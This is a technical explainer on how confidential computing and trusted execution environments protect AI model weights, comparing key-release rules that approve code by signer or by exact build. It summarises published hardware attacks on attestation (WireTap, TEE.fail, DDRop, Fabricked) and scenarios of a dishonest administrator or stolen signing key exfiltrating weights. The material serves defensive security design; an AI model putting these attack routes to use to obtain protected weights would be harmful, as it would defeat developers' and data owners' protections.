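# How trusted hardware decides which code may handle AI model weights: approval by signer and approval by exact build

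## What confidential computing protects and who has to be trusted

Confidential computing lets a program run on a machine whose operator cannot read the program's memory. The processor isolates an area of the machine, encrypts that area's memory, and signs a statement of which code it loaded there, so that someone elsewhere can check the code before sending it a secret. AI developers can use the technique to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent for the computing needed to process about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights pays only to run the model, and can use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

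A developer may keep its encrypted weights in a cloud provider's data centre. When a hospital sends a prompt, the provider's machines must multiply numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, and for that they need the weights unencrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet mature enough for large-scale AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. So the unencrypted weights must at some point be in the memory of a computer that the developer does not own.

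That moment matters to three parties. The model owner wants to hide the weights and the model's architecture from the cloud provider and from users. The hospital, which owns the data, wants to hide its prompts and the answers from the cloud provider and the model owner. The cloud provider, which owns the machines, has no secret of its own in this exchange, but it wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot read theirs.

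A service can hide the weights, the prompts, or both. For example, a provider could decrypt every prompt when it arrives and still have no access to the weights. When a service hides both, one program handles the weights and the prompts, so all three parties have reason to care which program it is.

### From a hash to a released key

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash can therefore identify the exact file. To add a digital signature to a statement, the signer uses a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the statement since. The check does not show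 that the statement is true or that the signer was careful.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates so that the operator cannot read its memory. The hardware can also prove to outsiders what code the TEE started with. Even the operating system's kernel, which can normally read everything on a computer, has no access to the TEE's memory. The hardware disables debugging features there too, because an operator could otherwise get around the protection by pausing the program and inspecting it. In some products the TEE holds a single program, and in others it holds a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer imitated in software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines with some form of this protection.

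An AI model's heavy arithmetic runs on a separate AI chip, so the protection has to cover that chip too. Some AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own TEE features. Designers can also connect a chip without them to the main processor's TEE, but then the weights travel between the two unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is not fully secure.

When a TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash, called the measurement, of the code and configuration it loads. The measurement belongs to one particular build, meaning one compiled and packaged version of a program, and changing a single byte of the build changes the measurement. The hardware then puts the measurement and the TEE's settings into an attestation report and signs it. A key server checks the report and releases the key that decrypts the weights if the report meets a condition called the approval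 rule. In its simplest form, the rule requires the measurement to match a reference value, which is the expected measurement. The developer can enforce requirements on the code that handles its weights only through the approval rule.

### Who vouches for what

Engineers' common names for the roles in this exchange come from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023. People often call it the RATS standard, after "Remote ATtestation procedureS", though it is informational and not binding. In one of its examples, which is close to the case above, a manufacturer sells devices that contain an encrypted machine learning model, and its server releases the decryption key only to a device whose protected area has passed attestation. The possible thief is the customer who bought the device.

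| Role | Task | In the cloud case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The TEE that runs the model |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against reference values and a policy | Usually a part of the key server |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The key server, when it releases or withholds the key |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly | The chip's manufacturer |
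| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements of acceptable code | Whoever built the program |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. A developer that writes its own inference program (the software that runs a trained model) and operates its own key server is the verifier, relying party and reference value provider. It still has to trust the endorser. Anyone who steals the key that the hardware uses to sign its reports can forge a report with any measurement in it, and no approval rule will catch the forgery.

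The need to trust the reference value provider is easier to overlook. Imamura (2026) writes in *Attestable Audit* that a match between measurement and reference value shows only that something with that hash is running. The verifier can compute the reference value itself if the program is public. If the program is secret, the verifier gets the value from the company that wrote the program and has to rely on that company for everything else about it, including whether it has a back door. Imamura traces the point to Sadeghi and Stüble, who argued in 2004 that a program's hash identifies it but guarantees nothing about its behaviour.

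This hardly matters to a developer checking its own code, but it matters a good deal to the hospital. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that if the model owner alone builds the program, the provider and the data owner cannot be sure that the model owner has not added a way to read the prompts, and that a program built by the provider could contain a way to read the weights. The attestation report would be valid in both cases.

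RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, allows any sort of comparison with a reference value, so a rule could require a version number above some minimum. Other documents call reference values "golden measurements" and treat the comparison as a test for equality. The RFC calls the people who configure the policies the verifier owner and the relying party owner. They have considerable power, because anyone who can edit the approval rule can admit any code.

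### What the attacker may control

A threat model is a list of what the defender assumes an attacker can do. For confidential computing, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker completely controls everything outside the TEE: the network, the storage that holds the encrypted weights, and the host machine, including the software that launches the TEE. The attacker may be an outside hacker, an employee of the provider, or one of the three parties, since each party treats the other two as possible attackers.

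Such an attacker can copy the encrypted weights and keep them for years in the hope that someone breaks the encryption or leaks the key. Anyone who controls the host can also try a quicker route, which is to start a different program in the TEE. Suppose the provider's dishonest administrator writes a short program that requests the key, decrypts the weights and sends them to an outside address. He loads it into a genuine TEE on genuine hardware, which measures the program correctly and signs a correct attestation report. If the report satisfies the approval rule, the key server releases the key. The TEE's isolation then hides the administrator's program from the developer, who can no more see inside than the administrator could before. Memory encryption and the hardware's signature both work as designed throughout this attack, so only the approval rule could have stopped it.

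Admitted code can leak the weights without being malicious. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the single weight at a position the caller gives. An engineer might have good reasons to want such a function, but a caller who uses it enough times obtains the whole model. Ordinary bugs are just as serious. The program in the TEE has to read data that arrives through the host, so an attacker who controls the host can send malformed data until some flaw lets him run his own instructions inside the TEE. The measurement usually covers the code as it was loaded, so a report issued after the break-in would look the same as one issued before it.

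An inference program loads a model and runs it, so it can be generic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that it contain no secrets, since anyone could extract them from the file, and they expect that one well-designed program could serve many models without frequent changes. Such a program would be easier to check, and an outsider could read it without learning anything about the weights. But a working inference program also includes a lot of software that its developer didn't write. The Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and a library for building and running neural networks, such as PyTorch, may all sit inside the TEE, and a flaw in any of them endangers the weights. Auditing that whole stack is a much larger task than auditing the few thousand lines that the developer wrote.

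NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its documentation for confidential virtual machines, lists threats that the technology does not stop. They include vulnerable inference code, a malicious machine image supplied by the model provider, an application that logs users' data, a compromised administrator of the key-release service, physical attacks, and side channels, by which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as how long a computation takes. Confidential computing protects secrets but does not prevent the operator from switching the machine off, so the other parties still depend on the operator to keep the service running.

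### RAND's conditions for the highest security levels

How much of this a developer must fix depends on who is likely to attack. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for model weights, ordered by the attackers that each should withstand. At Security Level 5 (SL5) a system could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Confidential computing first appears one step lower, at Security Level 4 (SL4), where RAND asks for it "when available". RAND thought the technology not yet ready for production in mid-2024 and included it anyway, because the experts agreed so strongly on its importance. It attaches three conditions:

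- The TEE includes protection against physical attack.
- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored nowhere else, encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only prespecified, audited and signed code, which decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs nothing except the model's response.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic present the conditions as applying to both SL4 and SL5 because SL5 inherits all of SL4's requirements. Their endorsement is not independent evidence, because Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Pattern Labs (now trading as Irregular), co-wrote the RAND report.

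Existing products do not easily meet these conditions. RAND said in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips lacked protection against physical attack, and NVIDIA excludes physical attack from the threats its confidential virtual machines defend against, so that protection has to come from guards, locks and tamper-proof enclosures. The condition on the key is also hard to meet, because a key server on a separate machine holds the key outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's wording effectively requires the key server to run inside the TEE.

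Besides approved code, RAND's SL4 calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected machines, with 5 percent of the weights' size per year as an example. At that rate a full copy would take twenty years to leak, but RAND cautions elsewhere in the report that a compressed or partial copy, which would leak sooner, may be dangerous enough. For SL5, RAND describes one option in which a sealed device holds the weights and permits only inference and limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The hardware must enforce those limits, and checking the code's signature is not enough. RAND knew of no such device. RAND seems to have judged that no approval rule is good enough by itself against the strongest attackers.

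The report's only revision, in June 2024, left the conditions unchanged. It added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and extended an appendix on attack methods. Later work considers how to build such facilities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on requirements that take years of planning, such as construction and hardware purchases. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites with strict partitions between systems and one-way data links.

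RAND's phrase "prespecified and audited signed code" leaves open how a key server should recognise such code when a report arrives. The word "signed" suggests signer approval, a rule that accepts any build signed with a named authority's key. The word "prespecified" suggests exact-build approval, a rule that accepts only builds whose measurements are on a list drawn up beforehand.

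## How running code is measured and the decryption key released

Both kinds of rule rely on a report about the code, signed by a chip in someone else's building. Suppose the cloud provider in the hospital example runs the model on an AMD server that uses SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines.

The AMD Secure Processor is a small separate processor on the same chip as the main processor. When the server powers on, the Secure Processor starts from its own firmware and prepares the machine before the main processor executes any instruction (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). It also holds the keys that encrypt memory and sign attestation reports. The hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and shares the hardware among them, starts later, and AMD's design treats it as hostile.

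To start a protected virtual machine, the hypervisor gives the Secure Processor an initial image, usually some firmware and an operating-system kernel. The Secure Processor generates a random memory key for this machine alone, loads the image and computes the launch measurement. It keeps the measurement in an encrypted record that the hypervisor cannot change. But the hypervisor still chooses the image, and if it substitutes another program, the only sign is a different measurement.

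### Measurement registers

An image has many parts, and a report has room for only a short summary of them. The hardware builds the summary in a measurement register, a storage slot that software can add to but cannot overwrite. The register starts at zero. For each component that loads, the hardware computes

new value = H(old value ∥ H(component))

where H is the hash function and ∥ means that the second string follows directly after the first. Products differ in what they count as a component, which may be a file or a single page of memory. AMD and Amazon use a hash function called SHA-384, whose results are 48 bytes long.

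In a toy example, each component's hash is a two-digit number. To update the register, the hardware writes its old value and the component's hash side by side as one four-digit number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder.

| Component | Its hash | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 00 |
| Firmware | 17 | 0017 mod 97 | 17 |
| Kernel | 42 | 1742 mod 97 | 93 |
| Inference program | 58 | 9358 mod 97 | 46 |

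Suppose an attacker substitutes a kernel whose hash is 43. The firmware still gives 17, the new kernel gives 1743 mod 97 = 94, and the unchanged inference program gives 9458 mod 97 = 49. A verifier that expects 46 rejects this result. The loading order also affects the result. Loading the original three components with the program before the kernel gives 78.

The toy hash lets an attacker hide tampering, which a real hash must prevent. Once the altered kernel has brought the register to 94, the attacker can load a program whose hash is 55, which makes the register 46 again because 9455 mod 97 is 46. With SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find such a program. The altered kernel also cannot reset the register to 17, because the register accepts only additions. This protection works only if each component is measured before it runs, so that bad code is already on record when it gets control.

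Anyone with the same files can repeat the calculation on an ordinary computer to get the reference value. Amazon's build tool for its Nitro Enclaves prints the expected values when it packages an image. For a value that depends on the customer's account, AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes hashing 48 zero bytes followed by the name of the account role. This is the register formula with an old value of zero, except that the name is not hashed first.

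### What four products measure

Imamura describes the same pattern of measuring and comparing across the main products, though they isolate different things and name the result differently.

| Product | What it isolates | Measured at launch | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program | MRENCLAVE: the program image as loaded | |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | MRTD: the machine's initial memory | Runtime measurement registers (RTMRs), which software extends after launch |
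| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Launch measurement: the machine's initial memory | Registers in a virtual security chip inside the machine |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a rented one | PCR0: the whole image; PCR1: the kernel and boot files; PCR2: the applications | PCR3: the account role of the rented machine; PCR4: that machine's ID |

MRENCLAVE usually covers the least code, because an SGX program does not have to include a complete operating system, but developers often have to adapt their software to SGX. A protected virtual machine runs ordinary software, but its measurement also depends on parts of the image unrelated to inference.

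Amazon's PCR3 and PCR4 describe the machine an enclave runs on, not the enclave's code. PCR3 lets a developer release a key only to an enclave on a machine with a certain role, and PCR4 only to an enclave on one particular machine. A machine has no ID until it starts, so a developer can compute PCR4 only after launching the machine. PCR8 identifies the certificate that signed the image, which matters for signer approval.

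Configuration can be as important as code. SEV-SNP includes in its launch measurement a page that lists the processor features the virtual machine should expect. The virtual machine must ask the hypervisor about those features while it runs, and it compares each answer with the measured page, so a hostile hypervisor cannot mislead it about them. A Nitro Enclave that starts in debug mode, where an operator can inspect it, reports zeros in every measurement register, so it fails any rule that requires a real measurement.

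Unlike the other three, Nitro relies on the cloud provider's own hypervisor to measure the code and produce the attestation document. A developer who uses Nitro therefore trusts Amazon's hypervisor, whereas AMD's design exists to avoid trusting the cloud provider's hypervisor. Some developers will accept trusting Amazon, but the guarantee then does not protect them from Amazon.

### Files that load after launch

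The launch measurement covers the machine's initial state. A virtual machine for inference may start from a small image and then read libraries, Python scripts and settings from a disk. If someone edits one of those scripts so that it copies the weights to an outside address, the launch measurement stays the same.

Linux can close part of this gap with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files selected by a policy when the machine opens them. IMA writes each file's path and hash to a log and adds the entry to a measurement register with the formula above. An attacker might alter the log, which is ordinary data, but cannot make the register match the altered version. The verifier therefore applies the formula to the log's entries in order. If the result matches the register value in the signed report, the log is complete up to the time of that report.

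The verifier then examines the entries. It cannot compare the register itself with a single reference value, because a busy machine opens its files in a slightly different order each time. Imamura describes policies that allow certain combinations of path and hash, accept a range of versions of a program, or reject versions of a library with known severe flaws.

The register must be out of reach of the operating system whose files it records. Intel TDX provides RTMRs for this. AMD machines usually use a virtual TPM, a software version of the Trusted Platform Module, the security chip that holds such registers in ordinary computers. SEV-SNP divides a protected virtual machine into four privilege levels. A small service module can run the virtual TPM at the highest level while the kernel runs at a lower one, and the hardware then stops the kernel from accessing the module's memory. Asad and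 colleagues point out that some deployments omit the module and run the kernel at the highest level. This is simpler, but an attacker who breaks into the kernel then gains every privilege in the virtual machine. An attestation report includes the privilege level from which it was requested, so a verifier can tell whether the request came from the module or the kernel.

IMA does not record all the code that runs. A policy that covers only executable files records the Python interpreter but not the script it reads. Code that arrives over the network and runs straight from memory leaves no entry, because no file was opened. The kernel also does the measuring, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can stop the recording, but cannot remove what the register already contains.

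A report can cover only what loaded before the hardware signed it. If the machine opens a new script after the key server releases the data key, the server can detect the script only by requesting another report, and by then the script may have read the weights. A careful design loads everything before requesting the key or prevents unlisted code from loading. Some systems block unlisted code with a container policy, a list of permitted program packages whose hash appears in the report.

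### Bringing in the AI chip

The approval rule must also cover the AI chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call it "native support" when a chip has its own TEE features.

Native support allows two designs. In the first, only the AI chip decrypts the weights. The key server releases the data key based on the chip's own attestation report, and the main processor only forwards encrypted data, so the host's programs don't need a TEE. In the second, the main processor's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the AI chip and sends them to it. Two TEEs therefore handle the weights, and the key server must check two reports.

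NVIDIA's H100 normally works in the second way. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential inference on commercially available hardware, pairs it with Intel TDX.

When the virtual machine starts, the main processor and the GPU set up a session that encrypts everything sent between them. The GPU signs its own report, which covers the chip's identity, firmware and settings. The inference program's measurement appears only in the main processor's report, so the approval rule needs both reports.

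A check must also confirm that the two reports come from the same computer. In *OpenPcc*, an outside service checks both reports and issues a single signed token, which also contains the virtual machine's public key. *OpenPcc* reports a test of this arrangement with Meta's Llama-3 8B, a small language model. The design's additions took up a single-digit percentage of the GPU's computing time per request, not counting the slowdown from the protected hardware itself.

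Processor makers have since worked on the connection between the processor and the AI chip. In older arrangements, software has to encrypt data for the AI chip and copy it through a shared area of memory outside the virtual machine's protection. AMD's Trusted I/O removes the extra copying by letting an attested device read and write the protected memory directly. It works only if the processor, the device and the virtual machine all support it, and the attestation report shows whether the platform has it. Intel's counterpart is TDX Connect, which Intel (2026) advertises as "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads.

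If a chip has no such features, the designer can instead extend the main processor's TEE to cover it. One way is to have the hardware reserve the chip for the TEE, for example by letting only certain processor cores reach it. Another is to treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE, so that the chip attached to it is inside the boundary. The second option is easier but puts a full operating system inside that boundary with the weights.

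In late 2026, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, from the H100 to the later Blackwell generation, are the main option with native support that a developer can buy or rent. Google combines its own AI chips, called TPUs, with AMD SEV-SNP in a service named Private AI Compute, and Apple uses chips of its own design in Private Cloud Compute. *OpenPcc* criticises both because the company that operates the service also vouches for hardware in it. (Its scorecard nonetheless gives Google full marks for separating those roles, perhaps because AMD vouches for the main processor.)

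Large models run on many AI chips at once, and the chips pass intermediate results to one another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of those links out of their design and treat the accelerator as one device. A developer who splits a model across dozens of chips has to establish that every chip is genuine and that the links are protected.

### The exchange with the key server

The virtual machine has now started, loaded its program and connected to the AI chip, but it cannot yet read the weights. Developers commonly encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a second key that stays in the key server. The encrypted data key can then be kept in ordinary storage beside the encrypted weights. The steps below follow the design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with a challenge added to prevent old reports from being reused.

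1. The TEE opens an encrypted connection to the key server. The traffic passes through the host, which can block it but cannot read it.
2. The key server sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The TEE generates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory. It asks the hardware for an attestation report that includes the challenge and the temporary public key, usually as a single hash of both.
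4. The key server checks the report's signature. It follows a chain of certificates from the chip's signing key to the manufacturer's root certificate, and checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them.
5. The key server confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, and applies the approval rule to the measurements and settings.
6. The TEE supplies the encrypted data key. The key server decrypts it, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
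7. The TEE recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip over the protected session.

The temporary public key stops the host from using a genuine program's report to steal the data key. Suppose the dishonest administrator runs the developer's genuine program in a TEE, collects its report, and presents the report over his own connection. The report passes every check, but the key server encrypts its response with the temporary public key. The matching private key exists only inside the genuine TEE, so the administrator cannot decrypt the response.

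The challenge prevents an attacker from passing off an old report as current. An old report is usually useless because the matching private key was lost when the TEE shut down, but an attacker could use one if they had exploited a flaw in the old program to extract the key while it ran.

Binding a report securely to a connection is difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, in which a client checks an attestation report while it sets up an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and with all seven an attacker could get a client to check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data to a malicious one. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.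 A key server that encrypts the data key to the public key in the report should be less exposed than one that checks the report and then relies on the connection, provided the private key has stayed inside a sound TEE.

Amazon's key management service can check Nitro attestation documents itself. A developer who uses a different key server has to write the checks, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is difficult and error-prone. They also recommend logging every use of the key. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when a TEE needs to load the weights.

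RAND's condition that the key exist only inside the TEE requires the key server to run in the TEE itself. Some TEEs have no permanent storage that only they can read, so a key generated inside one is lost at shutdown. One workaround is to keep the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never switches off. A power failure would then erase the key, and the stored weights could not be decrypted unless a second such TEE held a copy.

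### Attacks on the attestation hardware

The exchange assumes that only genuine hardware can sign a report and that the measurement in the report is true. Since 2025, academic researchers have broken both assumptions on server processors that cloud providers use.

Two attacks from autumn 2025 targeted servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke the attestation of Intel SGX. SecurityWeek reported that it required physical access to the server and equipment worth less than $1,000. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, let the researchers read and change memory that SGX was supposed to protect. KU Leuven said the attack needed only limited access to the server's motherboard and hardware costing less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledged that both attacks could expose the keys that sign SGX reports.

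The WireTap group went on to attack DDR5, the memory in newer servers, in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They extracted Intel's attestation keys from machines that Intel's own status check rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign an SGX or TDX report containing any measurement, without a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected GPU workloads, by presenting another computer's report as their own. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered secret signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine. The equipment again cost under $1,000. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. The attack takes three minutes, according to a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

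Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also indicated it could not repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and they expect the weakness to last.

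In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that an attacker can forge a measurement without stealing a signing key. They started their own virtual machine on Intel TDX and gave it the launch measurement of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The forgery works even in the stronger of TDX's two memory-protection modes. In the default mode, they could also read a victim's memory without leaving a sign in the victim's attestation. The attack requires $159 of parts, one brief visit to the server and control of its software. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited and that there is no simple software patch. Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings and said that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their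 threat models.

That defence does not help against attacks that need only software, such as Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious cloud host could use it to read and change the memory of virtual machines under SEV-SNP and to forge their attestation reports. It succeeded 100 percent of the time in the researchers' tests. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD accepted the flaw as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates for three generations of processors. The fix protects key servers only if they refuse attestation reports from older firmware.

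AMD ties the key that signs a report to the firmware version, so a chip with old firmware should be unable to sign as if it had been updated. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that defeats this protection on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, by extracting the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. This attack also works through software alone. Checking the firmware version doesn't help once a chip's secret has leaked, so a cautious developer would exclude Milan chips from handling valuable weights.

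An attacker who can forge a report can defeat both signer approval and exact-build approval by filling in the signer or measurement that the rule expects. The attacker can often look up the measurement, because developers publish reference values so that outsiders can check them.

The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but it requires an odd kind of trust in the provider. Asad and colleagues observe that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the machines. Under AMD's threat model, the company is untrusted in the first role and trusted in the second. This leaves out a provider's technician with a few minutes at the rack and a government that orders the provider to open the building, both of whom De Meulemeester and colleagues name as possible attackers. The exclusion is much less reasonable when a developer ships encrypted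 weights to a customer's own premises, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as a use for confidential computing. The customer then has unlimited time alone with the machine, and $159 in parts for an attack is trivial beside the cost of training a leading model.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users of TEEs verify where a machine is, or accept reports only from individual processors known to be in secure places. A key server could add a list of such processors to its approval rule. An attacker who bought a server and extracted its keys at home would then not receive the decryption key, because his processor would not be on the list. The list would not stop a technician with access to a listed machine, who could extract its signing key and use it from anywhere until someone noticed and removed the processor from the list.

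## Approval by signing authority

Suppose the developer in the hospital example signs each release of its inference program with a private key reserved for that purpose. The key server can then recognise the program by its signer, using a rule such as this:

accept if signer = K and product = P and version ≥ v and debugging = off

K is the hash of the developer's public key. P is a number the developer assigned to the inference program, and v is the lowest security version number the developer still allows. *enclave_verify.c*, a sample verifier Intel published for SGX, tests these four conditions in one short function. According to its comments, a production service should never accept a program in debug mode.

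Here is how a rule that requires signer K, product 1 and at least version 5 treats seven programs:

| Program in the TEE | Signer | Product | Version | Debugging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current inference program | K | 1 | 5 | off | Accept |
| Next release | K | 1 | 6 | off | Accept |
| Old release with a known flaw | K | 1 | 4 | off | Refuse |
| The developer's billing program | K | 2 | 6 | off | Refuse |
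| Current program in debug mode | K | 1 | 5 | on | Refuse |
| Copy altered and re-signed by the provider's administrator | J | 1 | 5 | off | Refuse |
| Malicious program signed with the developer's stolen key | K | 1 | 6 | off | Accept |

The key server accepts any program that has the approved signer's signature and the product and version numbers the rule requires. It therefore accepts a new release without being updated. A thief who has the signer's private key can also get a malicious program accepted, because the signer chooses those numbers.

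Real rules often check less. The first SGX rule in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* checks only the signer. Unless another policy prevents it, that rule would also release the key to the billing program and the old release with the known flaw. Microsoft describes its next example as checking the signer "or" the measurement, but the rule as written requires both. A developer who trusted the description would find that new releases failed to start.

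### How the hardware reports the signer

Every SGX program comes with a 3,072-bit RSA signature and with the product ID and security version number that the signer assigned. When a machine starts the program, the processor computes the program's measurement and checks it against the signed one, as Anjuna's *Identifying the Software in Intel® SGX* explains. The processor then records two values for use in attestation reports: MRENCLAVE, the measurement, and MRSIGNER, the SHA-256 hash of the signer's public key. *Enclave Operation*, a chapter of Intel's processor manual, presents MRSIGNER as a way to approve a program by its author without maintaining a list of measurements.

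The processor checks that the signature is valid, but not whose key made it. The provider's dishonest administrator can therefore take the developer's program, add a few lines that copy the weights, generate his own key pair and sign the result. The signature matches the altered program, so the processor starts it and later signs an accurate report. The only sign of trouble is that MRSIGNER contains the hash of the administrator's key. If the key server confirms that the report is genuine but doesn't compare MRSIGNER with K, it releases the data key.

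AMD's SEV-SNP reports a signer only if the hypervisor supplies an optional signed record, the identity block, when it launches the virtual machine. According to AMD's firmware specification, the block contains the expected launch measurement, the machine's permitted settings and identifying information. The Secure Processor compares the measurement and settings with the actual ones, checks the signature, and stops the launch if any check fails. If the launch succeeds, the machine's reports include a SHA-384 hash of the public key that verified the block.

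The hypervisor supplies that public key too, so a hostile hypervisor can substitute its own key or omit the block, which makes the hash zero. As with SGX, the key server has to check the hash against an expected value. AMD also lets a second key, the author key, sign the first. A developer could keep the author key offline for years and base its approval rule on that key, then replace the everyday signing key without changing the rule.

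A hash in the signer field does not prove that anyone holds a signing key. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes how its product Contrast uses the identity block without asking customers to trust Edgeless. The software fixes the signature in advance and calculates a public key that makes it valid for that particular block, instead of generating a private key and signing with it. Nobody ever has the matching private key or a practical way to compute it. A different block gives a different public key, so the "signer" in the report identifies one exact build with one group of settings.

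In Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the register PCR8 measures the signing certificate. AWS notes that a rule based on PCR8 keeps working when the image or the rented machine changes, and recommends combining it with PCR3, which measures the machine's account role. Nitro's six measurements include no product ID or version number, so a developer with several products needs a separate certificate for each. An enclave will not start if its certificate has expired, and replacing the certificate changes PCR8, so the rule must be updated with the new value.

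Google's Confidential Space, a service that lets organisations give a program access to their data inside a TEE, checks signatures in software, not hardware. Google's attestation service verifies any signatures on the container (a packaged program) and puts the fingerprints of the valid signers' public keys in a token. The data owner's rule requires the token to contain a particular fingerprint, so the data owner relies on Google's service to have checked the signature.

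### From a code change to a signature

Suppose an engineer rewrites the part of the inference program that groups prompts into batches. A colleague reviews and approves the change, and the engineer merges it into the main copy of the source code. A build server fetches the source, downloads the required third-party libraries, compiles everything and packages the result. It sends the new build's measurement to a signing service that holds the private key, then attaches the returned signature to the build. The developer ships the signed build to the cloud provider. A TEE there starts the build, and the key server finds K in the report.

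The signature proves that a person or machine with access to the private key signed the measurement. It doesn't prove that the build server compiled the source that the reviewer read, that the reviewer understood it, or that the libraries were harmless. If the developer has strict procedures for all of this, the signature is reasonable evidence that people followed them, provided that nobody can use the key without following them. For the highest security levels, RAND calls for code that is audited as well as signed, and a signature is evidence of an audit only if the signer never signs without one.

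### Reasons to trust a signer

Approval by signer lets new builds run without a rule change. Under exact-build approval, everyone who controls a key must add the new build's measurement to a list before the release can run. Google gives avoiding this step as the main reason for supporting signatures in Confidential Space. Avoiding it matters most when a release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, because the flawed build stays in service until each key server's list includes the new one.

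A stable rule is also easier to protect. If the rule changes every week, some person or script needs permanent permission to edit it, and an attacker could misuse that permission. A rule that names only K can stay the same for years, so the developer can make edits slow and easy to notice.

Signatures also help when the code is secret. A hospital can learn very little from the hash of a secret program, and it may lack the skill to read inference code. A competent independent auditor could read the code under a confidentiality agreement and sign it for the hospital. In a similar example from Google's tutorial, the fictional Secundus Bank writes a program to query customer data owned by Primus Bank. Primus reads the code of each version and signs the container, and its rule releases the data only to containers with its signature. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* adds that the signature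 condition lets several parties agree on one program that may use their data.

Finally, a signer can be held accountable. A hospital can name the signer in a contract, and a signer that has kept its key safe can hardly deny approving a build signed with that key.

Google goes further and says that moving from measurements to signatures causes "no security regression", because the trust boundaries stay the same. Primus does decide what runs in either case, but the claim holds only if Primus protects the signing key at least as well as the rule. An attacker who wants to add a measurement to Primus's list has to change the rule, and Primus can see the new entry and delete it. With a copy of the signing key, the attacker can approve any number of programs on his own computer without changing the rule.

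### Stolen keys

Signing keys can leak, as happened with Secure Boot, the feature by which a PC checks signatures on its start-up software. Secure Boot depends on a master key called the platform key. In 2024 the firmware security company Binarly reported that manufacturers had shipped PCs with a test key from AMI, a firmware supplier, that was marked "DO NOT TRUST". Someone had put the private key on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in a file with a four-character password. Anyone with that private key could bypass Secure Boot on the PCs that used it. Binarly found the key in more than 200 device models and similar test keys in about 300 others, and named the problem PKfail.

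SGX developers could make the same mistake. Intel's white paper on signing mentions a private key that comes with its sample programs for Linux, for use in testing. A developer who used that key in production and set K to match would accept code signed by anyone who had downloaded the samples.

On SGX, a thief with the signing key may not need the key server. SGX can give a program a storage key derived from the signer's identity, so a new release can read what an older one saved. *Enclave Operation* explains that programs signed with the same key share keys and data this way. If the inference program had saved the data key on a machine, encrypted with such a storage key, an administrator with the stolen signing key could start his own program on that machine and decrypt the data key.

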